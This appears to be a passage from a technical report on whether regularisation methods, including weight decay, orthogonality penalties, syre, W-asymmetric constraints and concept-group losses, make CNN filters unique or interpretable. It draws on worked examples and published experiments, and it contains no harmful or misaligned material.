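Regularisation can remove some of the freedom in a CNN's filters, but none of the methods below guarantees that two training runs produce the same filters. Weight decay fixes the scale of each filter. Holding some weights constant can fix the order of the channels, but this lowers accuracy and lengthens training. The shapes of the filters still depend on the data, the training loss and sometimes the random seed.

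### Weight decay and scale

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. Let a be the norm of a channel's filter (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and b the norm of its outgoing weights. If a ReLU follows the filter, multiplying the filter by s and dividing the outgoing weights by s leaves the function unchanged, but the penalty becomes

s²a² + b²/s².

This is lowest only at s = √(b/a), where the filter and the outgoing weights both have norm √(ab) and the channel contributes 2ab to the penalty.

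An earlier example had a filter s × (−1, 0, 1) with outgoing weight v, where fitting the data required sv = 3. Without weight decay, one run ended at s = 1.54 and another at s = 1.30, because the difference 2s² − v² kept its initial value during training. With weak weight decay, this difference shrinks towards zero, and both runs approach s = 1.46 and v = 2.06. This can happen slowly. If each step shrinks every weight by 0.001%, the difference halves about every 35,000 steps, so the result of a short run can still depend on its starting scale.

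In a deep network the channels can't be balanced independently, because rescaling one changes the incoming weights of the next layer. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (Stock, Graham and colleagues, 2019) therefore balances the layers in turn, repeatedly. For example, a chain could have three weights, 8, 1 and 1, with a ReLU after each of the first two. Balancing the first two weights gives 2.83, 2.83 and 1, and balancing the last two then gives 2.83, 1.68 and 1.68. Further rounds approach 2, 2 and 2, which keeps the product at 8 but lowers the sum of squares from 66 to 12.

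Stock and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the only rescaling with the smallest norm, provided every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming and one nonzero outgoing weight. They extend the method to convolutional layers, max-pooling and shortcuts with learned weights.

The theorem fixes the scaling of a given network's filters. It does not fix the order of the channels, and two networks that compute different functions still end with different filters. The paper's experiments measure accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network reached 88.94% without balancing and 89.31% with a round of balancing after every training step. Batch normalisation alone gave 90.32%, and combining it with balancing gave 91.35%.

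Batch normalisation complicates the argument about scale. It divides a channel's output by the output's own spread, so halving a filter's weights leaves the normalised output unchanged and the outgoing weights don't need to compensate. The penalty then falls whenever the filter shrinks and has no minimum at any positive size. The filter's size therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

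Someone who only wants to compare two trained networks can also remove differences in scale after training. Stock and Gribonval describe a network by the product of the weights along each path from input to output, which rescaling does not change. In the example, both runs have the path products −3, 0 and 3, although their filters differ in scale.

### Does the smallest norm single out one set of filters?

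Once every channel is balanced, weight decay is equivalent to penalising the sum of the products ab. We can use this sum to check which of the other freedoms remain.

Weight decay can settle the direction of some filters that the network's function leaves undetermined. In the earlier example, two pairs of opposite filters passed a linear signal through a ReLU layer, and any two pairs based on vectors that add up to (1, 1) computed the same function. The products of each filter's norm and the size of its output weight sum to 4 for the pairs based on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and to 6.47 for those based on (2, 1) and (−1, 0). The sum is lowest, at 2.83, when both pairs point along (1, 1), so weight decay favours that direction.

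Weight decay does not determine how many copies of a filter a layer learns. The rise filter (−1, 0, 1) with outgoing weight 1.41 has squared weights that sum to 4. Two channels that each have the filter (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and outgoing weight 1 compute the same function, and their squared weights also sum to 4. An unequal split, with 0.6 times the original weights in one channel and 0.8 times in the other, gives the same function and the same sum. If a layer has spare channels, weight decay therefore permits exact duplicates and does not even guarantee that the filters are distinct.

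It also does not favour either the three rise detectors or the three fall detectors that compute the same function, because each fall filter is the negative of a rise filter and has the same norm.

The smallest norm may not even determine the function. Suppose a layer without biases must output 2 on the windows (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Two networks can do this equally cheaply:

| Filters | Outgoing weight | Sum of ab | Output on (−1, 1, 0) | Output on (0, −1, 1) | Output on (−1, 0, 1) |
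|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) | 1 each | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both networks have the smallest sum of any network of this kind that fits the two windows. An analyst would say that the first measures the rise across the whole window and that the second has separate detectors for the window's two halves. They give different outputs on the third window, so they are different functions. Mixtures of the two also have this minimum sum.

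This tie is a coincidence, because it requires the two training windows to be exactly 120 degrees apart. The single filter has the lower penalty if they are slightly closer together, and the two filters do if they are slightly further apart. But a tiny change in the data can therefore replace one set of filters with another that has a quite different interpretation.

Whether the penalty includes the biases also matters. In *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) show that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single input value, the norm needed to represent a function depends on how much its slope changes in total. If the penalty includes the biases, a change of slope at position x counts √(1 + x²) times as much.

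For example, suppose a network must map the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the outputs 0, 0, 1 and 3. One unit that switches on at 1.5 with slope 2 fits all four points. So do two units that switch on at 1 and 2 with slope 1 each. Without a penalty on biases, the total penalty is 2 for both solutions and for many others with more units. With the bias penalty, the total is 2 × √3.25 ≈ 3.61 for the single unit and √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 for the pair, so the single unit has the lower penalty.

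Boursier and Flammarion prove that in their setting the extra factor makes the smallest-norm function unique and keeps the number of bends low. Leaving the biases out of the penalty allows solutions with needless bends. But their networks have only one input value, so there is hardly any filter to interpret, and the theorem doesn't cover windows of several values. In the 120-degree example, penalising the bias would break the tie in favour of the single filter, but this doesn't rule out ties on other data. Even where the function is unique, the network's units can be reordered or split into proportional copies.

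### Orthogonality penalties

A more direct way to keep filters different is to penalise them for not being at right angles. With the filters as the columns of T, the usual form is

‖TᵀT − I‖².

The diagonal of TᵀT holds the squared lengths of the filters, and the other entries hold their inner products. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when all filters have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

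Like the norm and log-determinant penalties of CTL, this penalty depends only on the singular values of T, so rotating the whole set of filters leaves it unchanged. It is weaker than the log-determinant penalty against duplicate filters. Two identical filters of length 1 make the log-determinant penalty infinite but add only 2 to this one, so a training loss that favours duplicates can outweigh it.

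Like CTL's penalties, it permits exact duplicates when a layer has more filters than values per filter. The first layer of a CNN for colour images often has 64 filters of 27 values each.

The penalty also allows shifted copies, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). A convolutional version of the penalty also compares each filter with shifted copies of itself and of the others:

Σ ‖G(d) − I(d)‖².

The sum runs over all shifts d at which the filters overlap. G(d) contains the inner product of every filter with every filter shifted by d, and I(d) is the identity matrix for d = 0 and the zero matrix otherwise.

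This condition is severe for a signal with one channel. A filter (p, q) that moves one position at a time has an inner product of pq with its shifted copy, so the penalty can reach zero only if p or q is zero, in which case the filter just copies a value.

With two input channels there is more room, since the inner products can cancel between channels. In the table below, each filter has two values for each channel, and both sets have a penalty of zero:

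| Set | Filter | Values on channel 1 | Values on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| A | 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B | 1 | (0.71, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| B | 2 | (0, 0.71) | (0, −0.71) |

The filters in set B are the sum and the difference of the filters in set A, divided by √2. Each filter in A combines a level in one channel with a change in the other. In B, one filter adds the left-hand values of the two channels, and the other subtracts their right-hand values. The penalty is the same for both sets, because rotating the output channels among themselves only rotates every G(d). With 64 output channels, such rotations have 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 dimensions.

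In a CNN with ReLUs, a rotation usually changes the training loss, so the data may still single out one orientation, although the orthogonality penalty does not help select it.

### Weight decay towards random values

All the penalties so far treat the channels of a layer alike, so reordering the channels never changes the total penalty. For the order to matter, training has to treat the channels differently. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) does this with syre, a small change to weight decay. Syre pulls each weight towards its own small random number, which stays fixed throughout training, instead of towards zero.

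Suppose two filters have one value each, the values 1 and 0 fit the data best, in either order, and the random targets are 0.1 and −0.1. With 1 first, the penalty is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the weight decay strength. With 0 first, it is 0.1² + 1.1² = 1.22 times that strength, so the two orders no longer have the same loss.

Ziyin and colleagues introduced syre to prevent duplicate units, not to make filters reproducible. Identical units stay identical under gradient descent, and weight decay pulls training towards such states because they have smaller norms than their neighbours. In one experiment, they trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits, starting with some hidden units identical. Ordinary training remained stuck, and it did worse the more units began as copies. With syre, the number of initial copies no longer affected the result. This lends some support to the first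 CTL paper's complaint that only random initialisation keeps CNN filters different, and syre offers a remedy that needs no log-determinant.

They prove that, under mild assumptions, the random targets remove all exact symmetries of this kind if there are only countably many. This covers the reordering of channels. To remove continuous symmetries such as rotations, each weight must also decay at a slightly different rate. For example, rotating a pair of weights (x, y) leaves x² + y² unchanged but generally changes 1.1x² + 0.9y².

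However, removing an exact tie makes little difference to where training ends. The effect is proportional to the weight decay and the size of the random targets, and Ziyin and colleagues recommend targets about a hundredth the size of typical starting weights. With targets that small, putting two filters in the opposite order raises the loss only slightly. Moving between the two orders would usually take training through weights that fit the data much worse, so a run that starts near the higher-loss order will tend to stay there, much as CTL can stop at a local minimum.

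Small targets made no significant difference to accuracy over ten runs of ResNet18, an 18-layer CNN, on CIFAR-10. But a random draw breaks the tie between rotations, so the chosen rotation is no more meaningful than the others, and another draw could favour filters with quite a different description.

### Giving each channel its own place

A stronger intervention is to hold some weights constant. For example, two filters of length three could have the left value of the first and the right value of the second fixed at zero. The filters (0, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 0) satisfy this constraint in that order, but not if they are swapped.

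In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) build what they call W-asymmetric networks on this principle. They prove that if every unit in a fully connected network has a different pattern of trainable weights, and the remaining weights are zero, no reordering of the hidden units fits the architecture. The inputs have fixed places, so each unit in the first hidden layer can be identified by the inputs it may use, and the same argument then applies to each later layer.

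In practice, Lim and colleagues set the constant weights to random numbers instead of zero, and make them much larger than the trained weights. In one example, the constants have a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights at the start. They expect nonzero constants to fix the scale of a filter too, since tripling a filter that contains the constant 2 would change the 2 to a 6, but they have not proved this. In CNNs, they hold constant either all the weights between certain pairs of channels or a few random entries in each filter, and report that both methods work well.

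In their main test, Lim and colleagues averaged the weights of two independently trained networks. If one network has the filters (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) and the other has them in the opposite order, averaging gives (0, 0, 1) twice, and both features are lost. If the filters are in the same order, the averaged network may still work. The table shows how much the averaged network's test loss on CIFAR-10 exceeded the mean test loss of the two originals. For comparison, they also averaged ordinary networks after reordering their channels to match.

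| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, reordered to match | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3.287 | 2.041 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide | 2.640 | 0.509 | 0.031 |

In the wide network the loss hardly rises, although the two runs did not find nearly the same weights. Across 10,000 small W-asymmetric ResNets, the average distance between two networks was 0.0051 per weight, compared with 0.0034 for ordinary ones. Training settings varied within both groups, which probably accounts for part of the distance. Still, the average of two networks can perform well even when their filters differ, so the low loss is evidence of a shared order but not of unique filters.

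The constants also lower test accuracy and slow training. The small W-asymmetric ResNets averaged 64.0% test accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary ones. An ordinary ResNet took 11 passes through the data to reach 70% training accuracy, while the most heavily constrained versions took up to 72 passes.

### When the data undo the constraint

Removing every exact reordering does not guarantee that a feature ends up in the same channel each time. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, call units identifiable if independent runs assign the same features to the same units, and show that this depends on the data as well as the architecture. (This is weaker than identifiability in the sense used so far, because the features themselves may vary.)

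Neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal, so a filter whose mask excludes the left pixel can get almost the same information from the middle one. Two filters with different masks may therefore be able to compute the same features on real images.

Bürgin and colleagues therefore measure how large a unit's trainable weights must be to produce a given feature. Suppose two units add their trainable weights to the constants (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the task requires the filters (5, 1) and (1, 5). If the first unit learns (5, 1) and the second learns (1, 5), their trainable weights are (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose squares sum to 2. If the units swap filters, the weights are (−4, 5) and (5, −4), whose squares sum to 82, so weight decay strongly favours the first order. But if the two values in every window are equal, only the sum of a filter's values matters. Both constants sum to 5 and both filters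 sum to 6, so weight decay favours neither order.

The danger is greatest when the data vary in few directions, because many units then have similar constant parts. For random constants, the smallest gap between any two of m units is roughly m^(−2/k), where k is the number of directions, times a factor that depends on k but not on m. With 64 units, m^(−2/k) is 0.016 for two directions, 0.35 for eight and 0.77 for 32.

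To test this, the researchers trained fully connected networks with layers of 64 units on artificial data with five classes. They averaged the weights of two runs and compared the training accuracy of the result with that of the originals:

| Directions in which the data vary | Drop in accuracy after averaging, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 15.7 |
| 32 | 6.1 |

The architecture had the same kind of random constants in every case, so the differences must come from the data. Each figure is based on only two pairs of networks, but the trend is steep and in the predicted direction.

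Bürgin and colleagues also trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. When the constants were zero, averaging two runs worked badly, and reordering the channels helped about as much as it does in ordinary networks. Masks alone therefore did not keep channels in the same positions across runs, despite the theorem that rules out exact reorderings. With large constants, averaging worked to some degree, and pairing each channel with the same-numbered channel in the other run gave nearly as high a total correlation as the best possible pairing. ResNets trained with a version of syre still improved after reordering, so some of their channels had changed places.

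A good pairing by number doesn't show that the paired filters are alike, since even a channel's best partner may be a poor match. Both runs also use the same constants. In the middle layers of the fully connected networks that the team trained on handwritten digits, 64 of each unit's 512 weights are constant. With constants of standard deviation 1 and the starting weights that Lim and colleagues describe, these 64 account for about 99% of the sum of the unit's squared weights when training begins, so much of the agreement between two such units may come from untrained random numbers.

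By contrast, the first layer of the ResNets, whose filters are the easiest to read, has 128 filters but only 36 constant weights, so at least 92 filters contain none. Only the constants in later layers can give those filters a stable position.

Bürgin and colleagues argue that keeping units in stable places conflicts with feature learning. Larger constants make it harder for a unit to take over another's feature, but also harder for it to learn any feature far from its constant part. They prove that when the constants dominate, a ReLU network with one hidden layer stays close to a network with random, untrained filters and cannot approximate certain functions well. Making units more identifiable this way can therefore make their filters less informative about the data.

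The table lists what each method removes and what it leaves open, apart from differences between the functions that separate runs learn.

| Method | Freedom removed | Freedom left |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, ReLU channels without batch normalisation | Scale; the choice among many sets of opposite filters | Order; proportional copies; some reversals of sign; occasional ties between functions |
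| Weight decay that includes biases, one input value and one hidden layer | Scale; the choice among functions that fit equally well | Order; proportional copies |
| Orthogonality penalty | Filter lengths and the angles between filters, if there are no more filters than values | Order; sign; rotations |
| Weight decay towards random values | Exact ties between orders; with uneven decay, also between rotations | Local minima with other orders |
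| Masks with zeros | Exact reordering | Scale; swaps that make little difference on the data |
| Large random constants | Order, if the data vary in enough directions; probably scale | The values of the trained weights |

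## Are distinct or unique filters easier to interpret?

Distinct or unique filters are not necessarily easier to interpret. In the best-known test, researchers rotated the outputs of a CNN layer, and 80% of its recognisable concept detectors disappeared, although the rotated outputs contained the same information. Penalties that rotation doesn't change, such as the two CTL places on its filters, therefore can't select the orientation that people find easiest to interpret. Sparsity and the activation function can influence the orientation, but even a filter with an obvious shape may have an unexpected role in a network.

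### How do researchers measure interpretability?

The simplest way to interpret a filter is to look at its weights. It is easy to see, for example, that (−1, 0, 1) responds to rises in a signal. In later layers, interpreting the weights requires knowing what the incoming channels detect. Even in the first layer, the weights don't show how the rest of the network uses the filter's output.

Researchers can also collect the inputs that activate a unit most and look for what they share. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) had people judge written descriptions of such images for AlexNet. The raters accepted a description for 57 of the 96 units in the first convolutional layer and 194 of the 256 in the fifth. But the strongest responses are a small part of what a unit does. In one case, the top images for a random mixture of units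 consistently showed heads, yet over the whole dataset the mixture matched heads less well than a single unit did.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an automatic method for describing what a unit detects. The method uses images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, it marks the 0.5% of positions with the highest output and compares them with the area of each concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the area the two cover together. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04.

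This threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 300, and they share 16, the score is 16/384, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a detector even though 84% of its marked pixels lie outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method also misses any concept that has no label. Among first-layer units that people could describe, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% and 91%.

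Bau and colleagues score a layer by its "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, so two dog detectors count once. "Unique" here is close to "distinct" as used so far, and doesn't mean that another training run would produce the same detectors.

A stricter test is whether people can predict a unit's response to a new image. In the usual version, participants see some images that excite the unit strongly and some that hardly excite it, then choose which of two new images excites it more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used this test and found that larger models, larger datasets, and different architectures or training schemes did not make units more interpretable.

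However, participants can often eliminate the wrong image without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the original test, they scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the baseline scores puts the transformer ahead, with a gain of about 26 points compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

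Colin and colleagues instead asked people to click where a feature would respond in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. They analysed answers from 377 participants about features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from six vision transformers. Typical clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 scored lowest in the clicking test and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. This suggests that how clear a CNN filter looks may be a poor guide to how well people understand it, although the study did not test CNN filters.

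The measures can also give different results. ResNet had more unique detectors than VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, but no architecture improved interpretability in the human tests in *Scale Alone*. Part of the difference comes from layer size, as VGG had the most detectors relative to its number of units.

### What happens when a layer is rotated?

Bau and colleagues asked whether single units are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of them. Suppose one unit detects dogs, with output d, and another detects cars, with output c. Rotating these outputs by 45 degrees gives (d + c)/√2 and (c − d)/√2. The first mixture responds to dogs and cars alike. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it.

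Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, so that each new output was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. It would have stayed about the same if most mixtures were as interpretable as single units. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both. To check that the rotated outputs were still useful, they froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the rest from new random weights. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original outputs and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

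The size of the drop depends on the list of concepts. A mixture might respond to something real that has no English name, and Network Dissection would not count it. But the same is true of the original units, and it would be odd for this to affect the mixtures so much more.

Later work suggests that the activation function makes single units more interpretable than rotated combinations of them. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated the rotation on three networks in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. Interpretability again fell in an ordinary ResNet-50. In a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU that normally follows each shortcut, rotating the outputs at that point made no difference. In a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation there, rotation increased the number of interpretable units. Before rotation, the two networks without this activation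 had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

This fits the symmetries of ReLU layers, which include reordering and positive rescaling but not, in general, rotation. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small CNN by transforming a layer before its ReLU, freezing the network up to that point and training the later layers for 50 more passes. A random rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than a random reordering and rescaling. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also found that retraining could not undo a random rotation in a CNN. Zhou and colleagues' retraining worked because they rotated the outputs after the ReLU, where the next layer can reverse the change exactly. Without an activation function, training is less likely to favour one orientation, although this doesn't explain why rotation helped in the ConvNeXt.

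The original orientation isn't fully interpretable either, because one concept can involve several units and one unit can take part in several concepts (*Making Sense of CNNs*, 2020).

Units can be readable without being the same in every training run. Bau and colleagues trained their AlexNet from three other random starts and found similar numbers of concept detectors each time, but those detectors could still be for different concepts. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* reports that matched units in two trained networks correlated less than those in two untrained networks, except at the narrowest widths. Khosla and Williams used a different baseline and found more agreement than randomly chosen axes would give.

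### Penalties that ignore rotation

Rotating a set of filters doesn't change the norm, log-determinant or orthogonality penalties, so these penalties can't make a readable set more likely than its unreadable rotations. If CTL does tend to learn readable filters, the cause must be the rest of its objective, where the non-negative, sparse codes do depend on the filters' orientation. Accuracy is a poor test of whether the learned filters are readable. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the original outputs and the rotated ones. For the same reason, CTL's results on faces and stock prices don't reliably show whether its filters are readable.

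Making the solution unique doesn't solve this problem. The positive definite restriction fixes an orientation by an algebraic rule unrelated to whether people can interpret the filters. The unique filters that copy single input values are extremely easy to interpret, but an analyst learns nothing about the data from them.

Evening out the channels may make them harder to interpret. Bau and colleagues found significantly fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation than in one without it, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% versus 50.0%). They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the channels, but they did not test this.

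### The case for distinct and sparse filters

Distinct filters are still useful. If half the filters in a layer are copies, an analyst has to read twice as many to find the same features, and the copies take up space that other features could use. *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method* notes that CNNs often learn filters with substantial redundancy, and aims instead for a compact set of informative filters.

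The number of filters limits the number of detectors, up to a point. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, many more unique detectors appeared, while accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, didn't add significantly more. Removing duplicates could therefore make room for new concepts in a narrow layer. Bau and colleagues suggest that wide layers may instead be limited by the network's ability to separate concepts, or by the number of concepts that help with the task.

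Sparsity gives a stronger argument because it can favour one orientation over another. Suppose dogs and cars never appear together, and a dog gives the outputs (3, 0), whose absolute values add up to 3. After the 45-degree rotation, the absolute values are 2.12 each and add up to 4.24, so a sparsity penalty favours the separate detectors. This may partly explain why ICA and sparse coding both produce filters that look like edge detectors when applied to photographs. Edge detectors are among the easiest filters to describe.

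But a sparse orientation separates concepts only if they occur separately. If two parts of an object always appear together and give the outputs (3, 3), the sum is 6, while the rotated outputs (4.24, 0) sum to only 4.24, so sparsity favours a single unit that detects both parts. That unit might be just as easy to interpret, as a detector for the whole object, but it could also combine things that happen to coincide in the training data.

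The best evidence linking interpretability to reproducibility is Zhou and Klindt's finding that more interpretable units had closer matches in other networks. But this doesn't show that forcing filters to be unique would make them interpretable. A unit that responds to something clear and common in the data could be both interpretable and easy to find again in other networks, without either property causing the other.

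### Training filters to share concepts

Some regularisers aim at interpretability directly. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, divide the filters of each layer into groups before training and encourage each group to learn one concept. This is nearly the opposite of CTL, which pushes filters apart. They make three changes to training:

- A group loss rewards filters in the same group for responding at the same places. If two filters are each active at four positions and share three of them, the overlap is 3/5 and the loss is 0.4.
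- A spatial loss rewards each filter for responding in one compact area of an image.
- The sum of the groups' norms replaces weight decay, which uses squared norms. Two groups of norm 1 then cost 2, while a single group with the same sum of squares costs only 1.41, so training tends to concentrate the weights in a few groups.

They measured the result with Network Dissection. The detector ratio in this table is the number of unique detectors in the last two convolutional layers divided by the number of filters there:

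| Dataset and network | Detector ratio, ordinary | Detector ratio, groups | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, AlexNet | 0.176 | 0.244 | 51.14% | 50.46% |
| Places365, AlexNet with batch normalisation | 0.199 | 0.223 | 51.32% | 50.46% |
| Places365, VGG16 | 0.189 | 0.210 | 54.91% | 54.91% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.150 | 0.164 | 56.30% | 55.09% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.139 | 0.142 | 71.79% | 70.55% |

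The ratio rose in every case, but by very different amounts. In the first row, the number of detectors rose from 90 to 125 among 512 filters. In the last row, it rose from 142 to 145 among 1,024 filters, and accuracy fell by 1.24 percentage points. The two ImageNet networks each lost slightly more than one percentage point of accuracy, although Varshneya and colleagues write that accuracy fell by less than 1 percent in each case.

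Most of the gain in the first row appeared with the group norm alone, without making filters respond alike. Across all five layers of that AlexNet, there were 130 detectors with ordinary training, 173 with the group norm alone and 185 with all three changes. For AlexNet on ImageNet, the corresponding totals were 136, 137 and 141. The ordinary networks were ready-made models from public collections, so other differences in training may also explain part of the gain.

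A test on artificial images gives clearer evidence, because the researchers knew which concepts were present. Each image contained two coloured shapes, and the network had to learn only whether one of them was a square. The images had 15 concepts, such as "red", "circle" and "red circle". The second layer had detectors for 10 of them with ordinary weight decay and for 14 with all three changes. So a layer can cover more concepts even when its filters resemble their neighbours.

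The human study by Colin and colleagues gives some support to the idea behind the spatial loss. Among the six transformers they tested, those whose features responded in compact areas tended to be easier to interpret. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 79.6 in the clicking test, compared with 71 for DINOv2. However, an ordinary supervised transformer of similar size scored 86, and the models also differ in other ways.

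Another approach is to change the network's operations so that its filters have a known meaning. In *Correlator Convolutional Neural Networks*, Miles, Bohrdt and colleagues (2020) looked for differences between the particle arrangements that two physical theories predict. Their network has only two filters, each covering 3 × 3 sites. All filter values are non-negative, and a penalty on their sum drives the values at unneeded sites to zero.

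The network multiplies the filter's responses at different sites instead of applying a ReLU. If a filter has the values 0.5 and 0.8 at two sites, the product for that pair is 0.4 when both sites are occupied and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these products for pairs, triples and groups of four. Miles and colleagues found that the groups of four provided almost all of the network's predictive power. They could then read the most important four-site patterns from the filters, and they recognised in one of them the trail that a moving hole leaves in one of the theories.

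The network performed about as well as a more complex ordinary CNN. Miles and colleagues tried to interpret the ordinary CNN in a similar way. They could tell which filters mattered but not what those filters measured, because a ReLU mixes the effects of single sites, pairs and larger groups. This problem would have remained even if the filters had been perfectly distinct.

### One filter with five values

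Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023), in *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, studied a CNN so small that it should have been easy to understand. The input is a signal of 32 values with a pulse in the middle, and the task is to estimate half the pulse's width. The network has one filter with five values, a bias, a ReLU and a final layer that takes a weighted sum of the outputs, with one weight per position. They trained it with small norm penalties on the filter and the final weights.

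The learned filter looked like a derivative, meaning that it responds to changes in the signal. But Dagès and colleagues couldn't see at first what the bias and the final weights were for. It took a mathematical derivation to find out. A simpler filter, (−1, 1), with a bias of 1 shows the main idea:

| Signal | Filter output plus bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 1, 1, −2, 1 | 1, 4, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
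| 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, 2, 2 | 1, 8, 1, 1, −6, 1 | 1, 8, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 1, −2, 1, 1, 4, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 4, 1 |

In the first two rows, the output at the left edge of the pulse depends on the pulse's brightness, so it doesn't help measure the pulse's width. At the right edge, the ReLU cuts the output to 0 whatever the brightness. The small positive bias makes the output 1 wherever the signal is flat, so this 0 stands out. The final weights are about zero on the left half, so the left edge has almost no effect on the final sum. On the right half, the weights fall steadily towards the end of the signal, so the sum depends on where the 0 is.

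The network finds the fall by its missing output and ignores the rise, although anyone who looked only at the filter would probably call it a rise detector. The filter, the bias and the final weights can be interpreted only together. The bias has to be positive but smaller than the response to the faintest edge, and the ReLU has to remove the response that the task depends on.

It is hard to explain what this network does with its filter, even though the filter is close to unique. The network has only one filter, so it can't have duplicates. Dagès and colleagues also argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, a derivative is the only kind of filter that works, although its sign can be reversed if the final weights are mirrored too.

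The filter's shape doesn't even show whether the network has solved the task. With dark pulses, as in the table's last row, the 0 appears on the left, where the network ignores it. Dagès and colleagues show that no derivative filter lets this architecture handle both bright and dark pulses. On signals without noise, the typical error was 0.54 pixels for a network trained on bright pulses and 1.51 for one trained on both. On images of disks, the successful and unsuccessful networks both learned an edge filter.

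The successful image network measures the disk's radius within a cone of about 45 degrees, in the direction its filter faces. A centred disk looks nearly the same from every direction, so the choice of direction matters little for the task. An analyst who saw a filter for diagonal edges might wrongly conclude that diagonal edges matter for the task.

### Brain scans

*Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method* reports a more practical kind of interpretability. After estimating up to three filters from brain scans and patients' scores on a cognitive test, the researchers used the filter outputs in a linear model with a sparsity penalty. The penalty set most of the model's weights to zero, and the researchers could use the rest to map the brain areas that the predictions relied on. They divided the data into ten parts, left out a different part each time, and kept only the areas that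 appeared in all ten maps.

The remaining areas lay mainly around the hippocampus, which shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease. A map based on the raw pixels was much more scattered. Filters from ordinary gradient training gave a weaker map that also highlighted less relevant areas, including some near the edge of the image. A fourth method's ten maps had no area in common, so the researchers kept those that appeared in at least six.

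This is encouraging, since the method found a medically plausible area without being given its location. But the researchers compared the maps by eye, and the rule for combining them favours methods that give similar results on slightly different data. The maps also show which areas the model uses, but not what the filters detect there. Each map shows only the largest value across the filters at each place, which hides the differences between filters. The method recovers the filters only up to an invertible mixture, so the finding about the hippocampus doesn't depend on giving any single filter a meaning.

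## What can be concluded about a model when its features differ between runs?

When two training runs produce different filters, an analyst can still describe each network correctly. A network's weights are fixed after training, so the analyst can check whether it has the rise filter (−1, 0, 1) and whether removing that filter lowers accuracy. A claim about the task or the data, such as "CNNs solve this task by detecting rises", needs evidence from several networks because it is a prediction about what other runs would learn.

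### What stays the same when the weights change

Take the earlier model with no ReLU, which adds three times the level channel of pair P to the rise channel and outputs 24 on the window 2, 2, 5. We can list the rise filter first, or triple it and divide its outgoing weight by 3, or replace P with the copying filters of pair Q, weighted 2 and 4. The function stays the same in each case, but some descriptions of the model stop being true:

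| Statement, with the rise filter listed second | Reordered | Rescaled | P replaced by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output on 2, 2, 5 is 24 | True | True | True |
| The filters span all filters whose middle value is 0 | True | True | True |
| Removing the rise filter lowers this output to 21 | True | True | There is no rise filter |
| Filter number 2 detects rises | False | True | False |
| The rise filter's squared values add up to 2 | True | False | There is no rise filter |

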